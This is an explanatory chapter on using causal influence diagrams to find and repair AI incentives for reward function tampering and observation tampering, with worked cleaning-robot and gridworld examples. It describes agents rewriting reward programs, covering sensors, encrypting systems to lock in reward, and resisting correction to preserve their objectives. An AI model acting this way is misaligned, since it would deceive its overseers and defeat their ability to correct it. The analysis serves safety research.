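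Users' preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users grew to like what they saw. An accurate recommender caused more, because it showed them the same topics repeatedly. The method is safe only if the delicate variables are *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence them is unlikely to harm them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable, although one bad outcome can prove that it isn't. They expect stability to be more plausible for the program that computes a reward, which designers can isolate, than for the tastes of their simulated users.

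The calculation also requires more than experimental data, because it combines the delicate variables as they would be after one action with the rest of the world as it is after another. No single trial can show both, and when effects unfold over several steps, experiments cannot generally determine the result without further assumptions. A simulator can calculate it by running both actions with the same random events, as the structural model of the robot does. Without a simulator, the designer has to approximate the result.

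The designer must also draw the right graph and be able to measure the delicate variables at least partly, which is hard when they are people's beliefs. Deciding which variables are delicate is an ethical choice. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the recommender build users' loyalty, on the grounds that a good service may fairly win customers. A designer who regards loyalty to an app as a form of dependence would protect loyalty too and get a different objective.

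## Checking a design for tampering with its reward function, and repairing it

An agent that can reach the computer running its reward program may be able to change the program. Suppose the cleaning robot works under design B, which gives a reward of 1 for a clean floor, and the reward program runs on a computer in the same room. The robot now has a fourth action, which is to rewrite the program, at a penalty of 0.1, so that it gives a reward of 1 whatever the state of the floor. This yields 0.90, while cleaning yields 0.68, so the robot rewrites the program and leaves the floor as it is. Design B removed the incentive to cover the camera, but it doesn't prevent the robot from tampering with the program.

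Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this *reward function tampering*. They distinguish it from *reward gaming*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without changing it. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of trying to win. One of their examples of tampering is a hypothetical automated system administrator that finds a variable in memory that always matches its own reward. It raises the variable far above its normal range, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, and some models then rewrote their own reward functions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate below 1%.

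### Adding the reward function to the diagram

As noted earlier, an ordinary Markov decision process cannot show tampering. Its state includes the reward program, so cleaning the floor and rewriting the program both follow the same path from action to state to reward. To separate them, the designer splits the state into the implemented reward function at time t, written Θₜ, and the rest of the world, Sₜ. The reward is then

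$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

The intended reward function, Θ\*, gets its own chance node, which the agent cannot observe. In a model with three time steps, the arrows are:

- Sₜ and Aₜ to Sₜ₊₁, as in any Markov decision process.
- Θ\* to each Θₜ, because the designers write and correct the program with the intended task in mind.
- Θₜ and Aₜ to Θₜ₊₁, because the program stays the same unless someone changes it, and the agent may be able to.
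- Sₜ and Θₜ to Rₜ.
- Sₜ and Θₜ to Aₜ, as information links.

The designer wants the agent to earn reward along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. An agent that tampers uses A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ instead. The path A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃ also lets a single change to the program raise later rewards. By the path test for instrumental control incentives, the graph therefore admits an incentive on the later reward functions. Whether the incentive is present depends on the model's numerical values. The robot would clean if rewriting the program carried a penalty of more than 0.32, and no agent gains by changing a function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

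An agent's influence on its reward function may also be legitimate. If the robot breaks a vase and the owner adds a penalty for breakages, the robot's action has indirectly brought the implemented reward function closer to the intended one. The graph shows that an action can change the implemented function, but a person has to judge whether the change is improper.

An obvious repair is to isolate or encrypt the program, which removes the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues doubt that such barriers will stop increasingly capable agents. In the repairs they favour, the agent may still be able to tamper with the reward function but has no reason to, because a different function scores its plans.

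### Rocks and diamonds

Their standard example is a *gridworld*, a simulated floor of square tiles on which an agent moves and pushes objects. The agent's task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a 2019 blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a version in which words on the grid spell out the implemented reward function, an idea taken from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. At first the agent earns reward for diamonds in the goal area, but it can push the word "reward" so that it earns reward for rocks instead.

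The paper's 2021 figure shows one diamond and two rocks. If each object in the goal area earns 1 per time step, an agent that brings the diamond there earns 1 per step from then on. An agent that pushes the word and brings both rocks earns 2 per step, while its intended reward is 0. Tampering takes time, so it yields more reward only in a long enough episode. If the first agent delivered the diamond after 5 steps and the tampering agent delivered both rocks after 12, tampering would yield more reward in episodes of more than 19 steps.

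The 2019 version of the paper has one diamond and three rocks, and its reward program can also subtract:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times \text{diamonds in goal area} + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times \text{rocks in goal area}$$

The two parameters start at 1 and −1, and each changes sign when the agent stands on a particular tile. An agent that changes the rock parameter from −1 to 1 and gets all four objects into the goal area receives an observed reward of 4 per step. The intended reward is 1 − 3 = −2, so the user is worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

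### Scoring the future by the current reward function

In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent predicts the states its plans would lead to and scores them all with its current reward function. A standard agent at time t scores a later state Sₖ by R(Sₖ; Θₖ), whereas this agent uses R(Sₖ; Θₜ). In the diagram, an arrow from Θ₁ to each later reward replaces the arrow from that step's own reward function. The agent might benefit if Θ₁ were different, but no path leads from A₁ to Θ₁ because the agent cannot change the past.

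The cleaning robot's current program rewards only a clean floor. Rewriting the program leaves the floor clean with probability 0.40 and incurs a penalty of 0.1, so it scores 0.30. Cleaning still scores 0.68, so the robot cleans. Scoring both actions with the current program applies the path-specific objective described earlier, with the reward function as the delicate variable and its present value as the default.

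The idea is older than the diagrams. Jürgen Schmidhuber used it for his *Gödel machine*, a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code. Bill Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a similar agent will not choose to modify its utility function.

The agent needs *query access*, which is the ability to evaluate the current reward function on hypothetical states. This is usually feasible because the reward function is a computer program, but the program must be able to read the agent's predictions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a companion paper, adds that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows the parameters of its reward function. A designer might prefer to use the agent's initial reward function, but the agent would then have to rely on its memory of that function. An agent that scores plans with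 its current memory has much the same incentives as one that uses its current reward function.

### Why the diagram needs several agents

If the reward function changes between two steps, the agent's actions at those steps serve different aims. Suppose the program in the gridworld rewards both rocks and diamonds at first, but later rewards only diamonds. The agent may bring rocks to the goal area and then remove them to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is called *time-inconsistent*.

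An ordinary influence diagram has a single decision-maker who maximises the sum of all utility nodes, so it cannot represent an agent that maximises different reward functions at different time steps. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore treat the agent at each time step as a separate agent and use a *multi-agent influence diagram*, in which every decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent. Agent 1 chooses A₁ to maximise rewards scored by Θ₁, and agent 2 chooses A₂ to maximise rewards scored by Θ₂. Θ₁ and Θ₂ both score state S₃, so S₃ has two reward nodes, one for each agent.

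Agent 1 can plan for its later change of aim or ignore it. The paper calls an agent that plans for it *TI-considering*, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. Such an agent has a path from its action to its own reward through the later reward function:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1$$

Here R₃¹ is agent 1's score for S₃. Agent 1 benefits if agent 2 keeps working towards agent 1's aim, so agent 1 has an incentive to preserve the reward function. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would generally have such an incentive. Later work confirmed this in formal models. In the model in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), each action also determines the agent's next policy or utility function.

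A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will keep its current reward function. In the diagram of its beliefs, a single agent chooses both actions to maximise rewards scored by Θ₁. Observing Θ₂ does not help this agent choose A₂, so the link from Θ₂ to A₂ is nonrequisite and can be removed. No path then leads from Θ₂ to the agent's rewards, so the agent has no incentive to change or preserve Θ₂. This diagram is deliberately wrong, because the agent will in fact choose A₂ to maximise rewards scored by Θ₂. The designer therefore needs a second diagram to show what will happen.

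Suppose the cleaning robot works under design B for two days, and the floor starts each day dirty with probability 0.6. The owner expects a guest who needs quiet, so they will change the program overnight to reward waiting. On the first day, the robot can clean and also lock the program against this change for an extra 0.1.

| Plan for the first day | Two-day score, TI-considering | Two-day score, TI-ignoring |
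|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.68 + 0.40 = 1.08 | 0.68 + 0.68 = **1.36** |
| Clean and lock the program | 0.58 + 0.68 = **1.26** | 0.58 + 0.68 = 1.26 |

Both robots use the first day's reward function to score both days. The TI-considering robot predicts that without a lock it will wait on the second day, which is worth only 0.40 under that function. It therefore locks the program, and the guest gets no quiet. The TI-ignoring robot expects to clean on the second day with or without the lock, so it expects no benefit from it.

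A designer may get one of these agents without choosing it. SARSA, a reinforcement-learning method that learns the value of the actions an agent actually goes on to take, may produce a TI-considering agent. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step, may produce a TI-ignoring one.

### Learning the intended reward function directly

In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the diagram, arrows from Θ\* to the rewards replace those from the implemented functions. No action can affect Θ\*, so tampering cannot raise these rewards. But because Θ\* is latent, the designer must supply a prior distribution over possible intended functions and a *likelihood*, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback under each function. The agent uses Bayes' theorem to combine them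 and scores a state by its expected intended reward:

$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s; \Theta_*) \mid \text{all states, actions and feedback}\big]$$

The appendix to the 2019 version gives a small example. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, each with probability 0.5. An expert who always tells the truth first says which. The agent then has two actions. It can try to gather a rock, which always succeeds, or a diamond, which succeeds one time in four. It can also ask the expert again, or ask a fool who always says "rock". A standard agent gets a reward of 1 for gathering whichever item the expert or fool named most recently.

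Suppose the expert has said "diamond". An agent that tries for a diamond twice earns 0.5 on average. An agent that asks the fool and then gathers a rock earns 1, so the standard agent asks the fool. A direct learner with a correct likelihood treats the fool's answer as uninformative, so it scores the plan to ask the fool and gather a rock at 0 and tries for diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent also scores that plan at 0, because it evaluates the rock using the feedback it had at the start.

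A direct learner cannot expect to move its own beliefs in a convenient direction. Whatever policy π it follows, the average of its later beliefs equals its present belief:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[P(\Theta_* \mid \text{later feedback})\big] = P(\Theta_*)$$

The agent can still benefit from more informative feedback, because knowing what the user wants helps it choose better actions. To account for this benefit when planning, it must include what it would learn in each future it considers. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn programmers against the tempting shortcut of forming a best guess of the user's preferences from past feedback and scoring every plan by that guess. This would produce a TI-ignoring agent, which doesn't plan for what it might learn.

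A wrong likelihood can undo the repair. Suppose the designer assumes that the expert and the fool each tell the truth 90% of the time. After the expert says "diamond", the agent is 90% sure that the user wants diamonds, so a try for a diamond is worth 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The agent expects that asking the fool would raise the value of each later try to about 0.29, because the answer might correct a mistake by the expert. With five actions left, the agent asks, because four tries after asking are worth 1.17 in total and five tries without asking are worth 1.125. The fool says "rock", and the agent now thinks that the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. It gathers rocks because they are easier to get, so the user gets no diamonds even though the agent followed Bayes' theorem throughout.

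### Using the reward function that a safe policy would have produced

A *counterfactual reward function* is the function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a safe policy. To score a plan, the agent:

1. predicts the states and updates to the reward function that would follow from the plan,
2. uses them to infer what the intended reward function might be,
3. works out what the implemented function would have been at each step under the safe policy,
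4. scores the predicted states by those counterfactual functions.

$$\sum_i R(S_i; \tilde\Theta_i)$$

The states in this sum result from the agent's real plan, while each reward function Θ̃ᵢ comes from the imagined history. In the diagram, the arrows into the rewards now come from these counterfactual functions instead of the implemented ones. There is no path from the agent's actions to the counterfactual functions.

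In the example with the expert and the fool, if the safe policy never asks the fool, the latest feedback in the imagined history is "diamond". Gathering a rock then gives no reward, even if the agent has asked the fool in reality. But if the safe policy asks the fool straight away, the counterfactual function rewards gathering rocks. The agent would then score 2 for gathering two rocks, even if it never asked the fool itself.

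A safe policy can also be too cautious. Suppose the cleaning robot's safe policy is to wait. Its brushes scratch the floor, so the owner adds a penalty for scratches. If the robot had waited, it would not have scratched the floor and the owner would not have changed the program. The counterfactual function therefore has no penalty, and the robot may keep scratching.

### Assumptions as missing arrows

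The TI-ignoring repair removes the incentive to tamper if the implemented reward function is *private*, *uninformative* and *state-based*. Each assumption rules out an arrow or link that would again give the later reward function a path to the agent's rewards.

**Private.** The implemented function affects the world only through the agent's actions, so no arrow leads from Θ₂ to S₃. This fails if others can read the function. Suppose a neighbour's robot will share its charging station only with robots whose reward functions penalise breaking agreements. The cleaning robot could then gain by adding this penalty to its own reward function, even when its current function scores the result. The 2019 version notes that similar cases arise in *open-source game theory*, where players can read each other's code and a player can change its own reward function to help secure a good contract.

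A later reward function is **uninformative** if the agent can't learn anything useful about the state from it, which makes its link to the later action unnecessary. Suppose the owner switches to paying the robot for cleaning the kitchen whenever someone spills something there, and the robot cannot see the kitchen. The new reward function is then evidence of a spill. A robot whose current function pays for clean floors everywhere would benefit from this evidence, so it has an incentive to influence how the owner updates the program. The designer can remove the incentive by making the agent plan as if it will not use later reward functions as evidence.

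The current reward function is **state-based**, meaning that it scores states of the world and not later reward functions, so no arrow leads from Θ₂ to the rewards scored by Θ₁. If the current program instead based reward on a meter that totals all rewards given, a later program that gave more reward would raise the total, and the robot would again gain by rewriting the program.

Direct learning also requires that the implemented function be private and that the intended reward not depend on it. But the implemented function and its updates should be informative, because the agent uses them to learn what the user wants.

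### Choosing a repair

The table shows the reward per step in the gridworld with one diamond and two rocks, both when the agent accidentally pushes the word "reward" on its way to the diamond and when it doesn't. These values hold if the direct learner knows that the user wants diamonds and the safe policy leaves the word alone.

| Agent | Collects | Observed reward | Intended reward | Collects after the accident | Observed reward | Intended reward |
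|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 rocks | 2 | 0 | 2 rocks | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 | 2 rocks | 2 | 0 |
| TI-ignoring | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 | 2 rocks | 2 | 0 |
| Direct learning | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 diamond | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 diamond | 0 | 1 |

Without the accident, all four repairs work equally well. After it, the two agents that use the current function switch to rocks, because that function now rewards rocks. Of the two, only the TI-considering agent has a reason to avoid the accident, for example by taking a longer route around the word.

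The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes the repairs as ways of removing causal links and distinguishes those that use observed variables from those that use latent ones. If an agent uses its current, observed reward function, its aim can change over time. Latent variables avoid this problem but are harder to specify and take more computation.

| | TI-considering | TI-ignoring | Direct learning | Counterfactual |
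|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to correction | Resists it | Does not resist it | Learns from it, if the likelihood is right | May ignore corrections that the safe policy would not have prompted |
| Time-inconsistency | Tries to prevent it | May undo its own work | None | None |
| What the designer must supply | Query access | Query access | Prior and likelihood | Prior, likelihood and safe policy |
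| Planning | For every reward function it might later have | For the current function only | With learning along every imagined future | As for direct learning, plus the imagined history |
| Remaining incentive | To preserve its reward function | None to influence its reward function | To get information from the user | To get information from the user |

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call an agent *weakly corrigible* if it has no incentive to prevent the user from changing its objective. A *strongly corrigible* agent also has an incentive to keep such changes possible and to avoid hard-to-reverse steps that the user might later object to. The TI-ignoring agent is weakly corrigible but may not be strongly corrigible. Suppose it can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, and it knows that the user wants only a million diamonds. If its current reward function rewards every diamond,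 it will start the process, even though it can predict that the user will try to change the function once there are a million. A direct learner can infer that the user would not value the extra diamonds, and so not start the process.

The direct learner's incentive to get information can also cause trouble. The agent could learn more by asking the user a helpful question, or by keeping them in the room until they answer. If the intended reward function penalises detaining the user, and the agent has learned this, it has a reason not to do so. Otherwise, the diagram doesn't guarantee that the agent will get the information in an acceptable way. The counterfactual agent has a similar incentive, because what the user says is also evidence about the counterfactual reward function.

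The TI-considering agent suits a designer who is sure the reward function is right and wants the agent to protect it from accidents and attackers. The TI-ignoring agent is better for a designer who expects to correct the function and cannot write a reliable model of the user. The latent-variable designs make sense when such a model is available and the agent might do something irreversible before anyone can correct it.

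The designs can also be combined. A direct learner can be TI-ignoring about changes to its own learning process, so it won't try to stop the user from replacing that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can make the process output the currently implemented reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring one. The 2019 version also suggests having agents of different designs vote on actions or veto each other's plans.

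### From planning to training

The blog post also reports an experiment in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper and earned more observed reward, while an agent that used its current reward function did much better at collecting diamonds. The second agent learned separate estimates of future value for rocks and diamonds instead of simulating the future, and its current reward function determined which estimate it maximised.

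This works when the designer can list the possible reward functions in advance. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need such a list. It treats each new experience as a possible change to what the agent values. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies' behaviour using the agent's current estimate of reward, and keeps the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score.

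The method was tested in a version of rocks and diamonds where diamonds earn 1 per step and rocks −1, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10. The standard agent learned to exploit the switch. The agent with the filter did about as well as one trained on the intended reward. The filtered agent had first trained in a version without the switch, so its initial estimate of reward came from experience free of tampering.

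The filter has to forecast the effects of training far enough ahead. In another gridworld, comparing the agent before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent the unwanted behaviour. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its estimates already favoured the new behaviour. Training the copies for longer solved this but required more computation. In three simulated robot-control tasks, training with the filter took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long as standard training.

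A simpler method did as well in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. It froze the estimate of reward after the initial training and let the agent learn from every experience. But in a task where the frozen estimate was inaccurate, the agent learned the unwanted behaviour and performed far worse than with the filter. The filter also depends on its estimate of reward. If the agent has already learned to value the wrong thing, the filter will not reject experiences that lead to more of it. This was the case in the boat race, where the points were part of the reward from the start.

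## Checking a design for tampering with observations, and repairing it

A reward program that nobody can rewrite still rewards the wrong thing if its input is false. Under design A, the cleaning robot leaves the reward program unchanged but covers the camera, and so gets a reward of 0.90 without cleaning anything.

*Observation tampering* is improper influence by the agent on the information the reward function receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call it "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

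### What counts as observation tampering

Rewriting the reward program is reward function tampering, and covering the camera is observation tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat observation tampering as one variety of gaming, in which the reward function gives the wrong reward because its input is false. Gaming can also happen without tampering. For example, if the program rewards the robot for every load of dirt it collects, the robot might tip out its dustbin to collect the same dirt again. The program and the sensor both work properly, and the fault lies in what the designer chose to reward.

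Observation tampering is harder to check for than changes to the reward program. A designer can run the program on any input and look at the output, but the mechanism that produces the camera reading takes the physical room as input, so the designer has to rearrange the room to test it.

An agent may also change its observations legitimately. A robot with a camera on its head changes the picture every time it turns, and its designer expects that. Tampering begins when the agent pushes the relationship between the observation and the features that matter for the task outside the range the designer intended. Checking the observation's relationship to the whole state of the world would miss this, because a camera with a photograph of a clean floor taped over its lens still shows whatever is in front of it. A better test is to intervene by making the floor dirty, which changes the reading only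 if the lens is uncovered.

### The model with modifiable observations

The diagram of a partially observed Markov decision process, described earlier, already has a node at each time step for the *observation mechanism*, and its rewards depend only on the observations. If Θᴼₜ stands for the mechanism, the observation is

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$$

In the simplest version, the agent and the reward function receive the same observation. To show tampering, the designer also draws arrows from Θᴼₜ, Sₜ and Aₜ to Θᴼₜ₊₁, because a sensor stays as it is unless the agent or something else in the world changes it.

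The designer wants the agent to earn its reward along the path A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, as the robot does when it cleans. An agent that tampers uses the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, as the robot does when it covers the camera. This second path meets the condition of the path test, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the observation mechanism.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues adapt their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld to show the problem. The agent now sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent wherever it goes, like pictures taped to a lens. If it tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

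The agent gets the most observed reward by visiting the diamond tile until all four visible tiles seem to hold diamonds, and then walking to the goal area. It never has to touch the real diamond. An agent trained by the method in *MONA* (2025) has no control incentive on states and rewards beyond the current step, so it would have less reason to follow this plan, which yields its reward only after several steps.

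### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an extreme version of the problem. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a program d for the box. If the world produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

$$o = d(o^e)$$

They considered four idealised agents, each able to learn about any computable environment, and asked which of them would use the box.

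A *reward-seeking* agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. At first it may doubt that the box exists. Let p be its probability that it does, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which allows for perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

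$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If the agent expects an average of 0.5 from honest work, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

A *goal-seeking* agent receives a utility of 1, one time only, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal but only three observations in a row to fake reaching it. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent will use the box when p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. A *prediction-seeking* agent receives utility for predicting its next input, so it programs the box to produce something predictable.

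Only a *knowledge-seeking* agent avoids constant use of the box. It looks for observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible, and it learns little from output it programmed itself. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) limits this result to boxes that cannot generate truly random observations, and describes the agent's utility function as very specialised. It doesn't suit a designer who wants the agent to do another task, such as cleaning a floor.

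An agent with a delusion box may still cause harm. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's program. They argue that, in a simple case, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The box already supplies maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only if something changes its program.

### When the agent needs the same sensor

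An agent can hurt itself by tampering with a sensor it relies on. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their whole observation, which blinds them. The reward-seeking agent's observation has separate parts for the reward and for other information, so it can overwrite the reward and still receive the other information.

Suppose the cleaning robot uses the wall camera to find its charger. Without the picture, it misses the charger half the time, and each miss lowers its score by 0.6. Covering the camera now scores 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 on average, while cleaning still scores 0.68, so the robot cleans. If the owner gives the robot its own camera for steering, covering the wall camera scores 0.90 again.

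The graph shows why. With a shared sensor, the observation O₂ affects the reward R₂ and also informs the next action A₂, which affects later rewards. Tampering can raise R₂ but may lower the later rewards along

$$\Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to O_3 \to R_3$$

If the agent and the reward function have separate sensors, O₂ splits into two observations, one for each. The mechanism behind the reward function's sensor then has no arrow to the agent's observation, which removes the path through A₂. The agent can therefore falsify the reward function's input without distorting its own observation.

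An independent sensor strengthens the net incentive to tamper unless the agent cannot reach it, even though it may look like a safety measure. A shared sensor is also weak protection, because the agent may be able to falsify only the part that matters for the reward, or may need the sensor so little that tampering is worthwhile even if it blinds the agent.

The separate observer may also be a person. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that shares a human's goals but may see different things. They count an action as interference if it gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward. They prove that even an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere, although a lone decision-maker never does worse by seeing more.

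An assistant may block the human's view because it knows something the human doesn't. Suppose the robot notices a leak that the camera cannot show, and its only way to warn the owner is to make the display go blank. The owner loses the picture of the floor but learns about the leak. An assistant may also hide information from someone who makes more mistakes when shown everything. An agent that shares a person's goals can therefore still have an incentive to block their view, so the designer has to find out what the agent gains by doing so.

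### Why nobody can simply build design B

Design B would remove the robot's reason to cover the camera, but engineers can't make the reward depend directly on the floor, as the diagram's arrow from the floor to the reward requires. The reward program receives signals from sensors, so the state of the floor is a latent variable that it can't read directly. Hibbard writes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent's utility would ideally be computed from the actual state of its environment, but this is impossible, so designers commonly compute it from observations.

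Adding sensors does not remove the problem. A second camera or a weekly inspection adds another observation with its own mechanism, which the robot might also influence. The repairs for reward function tampering don't help either. If the current reward program takes the camera reading as its input, a robot that uses that program to score its plans gives covering the camera a score of 0.90, and so covers it.

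Design B is still useful as a standard. The designer can look for a reward that a program can compute and that leads the robot to the same choices it would make under Design B.

### Rewards based on the whole history

A reward function can use more than the latest observation. A *history-based* reward takes everything the agent has seen and done:

$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \dots, O_t, A_t)$$

Suppose the robot's program gives a reward of 1 for a "clean" reading only if the robot has not covered the camera. Cleaning still scores 0.68 and waiting 0.40, but covering scores −0.10, so the robot cleans.

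Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give a general argument that some reward function will make an optimal agent behave as intended. Take the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If the set is not empty, a reward function can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues apply the argument to observation tampering. The history shows which deterministic policy the agent has followed so far. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function can reward the agent only for following that policy. In the fake-diamond gridworld, it would reward only an agent that takes one step up, moves to the right, and then stops.

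The existence argument is little help in practice. A designer who can write down the right sequence of moves might as well program the agent to make them. Reinforcement learning is useful when the designer can recognise success but doesn't know how best to achieve it, and the argument doesn't show how to write a function that recognises success from observations that can be falsified. Leike and colleagues list further obstacles if the reward function is itself a trained model. The model may be unable to represent the right function, need too much data to learn it, or generalise badly to new histories.

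The robot's rule against covering has the same weakness, because it blocks only the method the designer thought of. The robot could still park in front of the lens or turn off the light, and the designer would need a separate rule for each. In an unpredictable environment, the observations must also contain some information about the task, or no policy that depends on them will perform the task reliably.

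History-based rewards also don't prevent reward function tampering. Once the agent has installed a new program, the old one no longer determines the agent's reward. But a designer can use a history-based function within the repairs for that problem.

### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

Hibbard starts from the way people judge things they can't see. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. This judgement comes from his mental model of the house, which he built from earlier observations. A film can fill his view without changing his opinion of the dogs.

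He proposes that an artificial agent compute its utility in the same way. The agent first learns a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then works out how probable each hidden history z is and averages the utilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this a *belief-based* reward. For the cleaning robot, the program would give a reward equal to the probability the robot assigns to the floor being clean after it sees the camera reading.

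| Action | Camera reading | Robot's probability of a clean floor | Average payment | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "Clean" 88% of the time | 1 after "clean", 0 after "dirty" | 0.88 | 0.2 | **0.68** |
| Cover | Always "clean" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Wait | "Clean" 40% of the time | 1 after "clean", 0 after "dirty" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The scores are the same as under design B. A robot that knows it has covered the camera learns nothing from the reading, because the reading would be "clean" whatever the floor looked like. Its probability stays at 0.40, so covering the camera does not raise its score.

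*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains that a reward computed from the agent's beliefs equals the true expected reward if the agent updates those beliefs with a correct model of its sensors and of how the world changes. Its probabilities are then the true ones given what it has seen. This answers the apparent problem that the agent earns reward merely for believing that things are good.

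The robot's model of its sensors has to include the effects of its own actions. If the robot does not know that a cover affects the reading, it believes every "clean" reading, its probability of "clean" rises to 1, and covering the camera yields a reward of 0.90. A robot that plans entirely with this mistaken model will not foresee that reward, because it expects a covered camera to report "dirty" as often as an uncovered one. A robot that learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives will discover that covering the camera increases them. The repair works again only when the robot learns from repeated experience that a covered camera never reports dirt.

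An agent with a belief-based reward often has a reason to keep its sensors working. In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable is set at random to true or false every four time steps, and the agent earns 1 at each step if its previous action matched the variable. An agent that watches the variable can be right on three steps out of four and must guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that uses a delusion box to control what it sees has to guess every time and averages 0.5. In a fully predictable world this reason disappears, because an agent that has learned an accurate model of the world no longer needs to observe it.

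### Beliefs that the reward function misreads

The reward program has to read the correct belief from the robot's internal state. That state might hold one number for "the floor is clean" and another for "the camera shows a clean floor". The two numbers agree while the camera is uncovered. If the program reads the second number by mistake, covering the camera yields 0.90, and the robot has the same incentives as under design A.

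Hibbard's agent faces this problem from the start, because the designer must define its utility before the agent has learned its model. The designer writes a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which an algorithm later matches to something in the model. The description may match nothing, or more than one thing, so Hibbard limits his claim to environments that designers know something about, such as the physical world.

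Developers of language models have begun to use related rewards. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a model to make fewer false claims. They based the reward on the model's internal features, which are patterns in its computations that indicate whether it treats a claim as factual. Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honest answers, so asking the model for its beliefs and rewarding the answers would not avoid the problem of interpretation.

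### A changing predictive model

A reward program that reads an agent's beliefs correctly may misread them after the agent learns. Suppose the robot's model stores its beliefs as two numbers, the probability that the floor is clean and then the probability that it is dirty. After further training, the new model stores them in the opposite order. The reward program still reads the first number, so it now rewards the robot for believing the floor is dirty. Cleaning scores 0.12 − 0.2 = −0.08, covering scores 0.50 and waiting scores 0.60, so the robot stops cleaning, although nothing in the room has changed.

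Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat this as another case of time-inconsistency. A TI-considering agent, which plans for its later change of aim, may want to keep its predictive model as it is, because of the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to A_2 \to B_3 \to R_3$$

Here Θᴾᴹ₂ is the predictive model the agent will use for its second action, and B₃ is the belief, computed with the first model, that determines the first agent's reward. The agent might resist training that would improve its predictions. It could also accept the new model and change the reward program to match, which would be a reason to tamper with that program. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the later model if the reward function stays fixed, the model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent plans as if it will not use later models as evidence.

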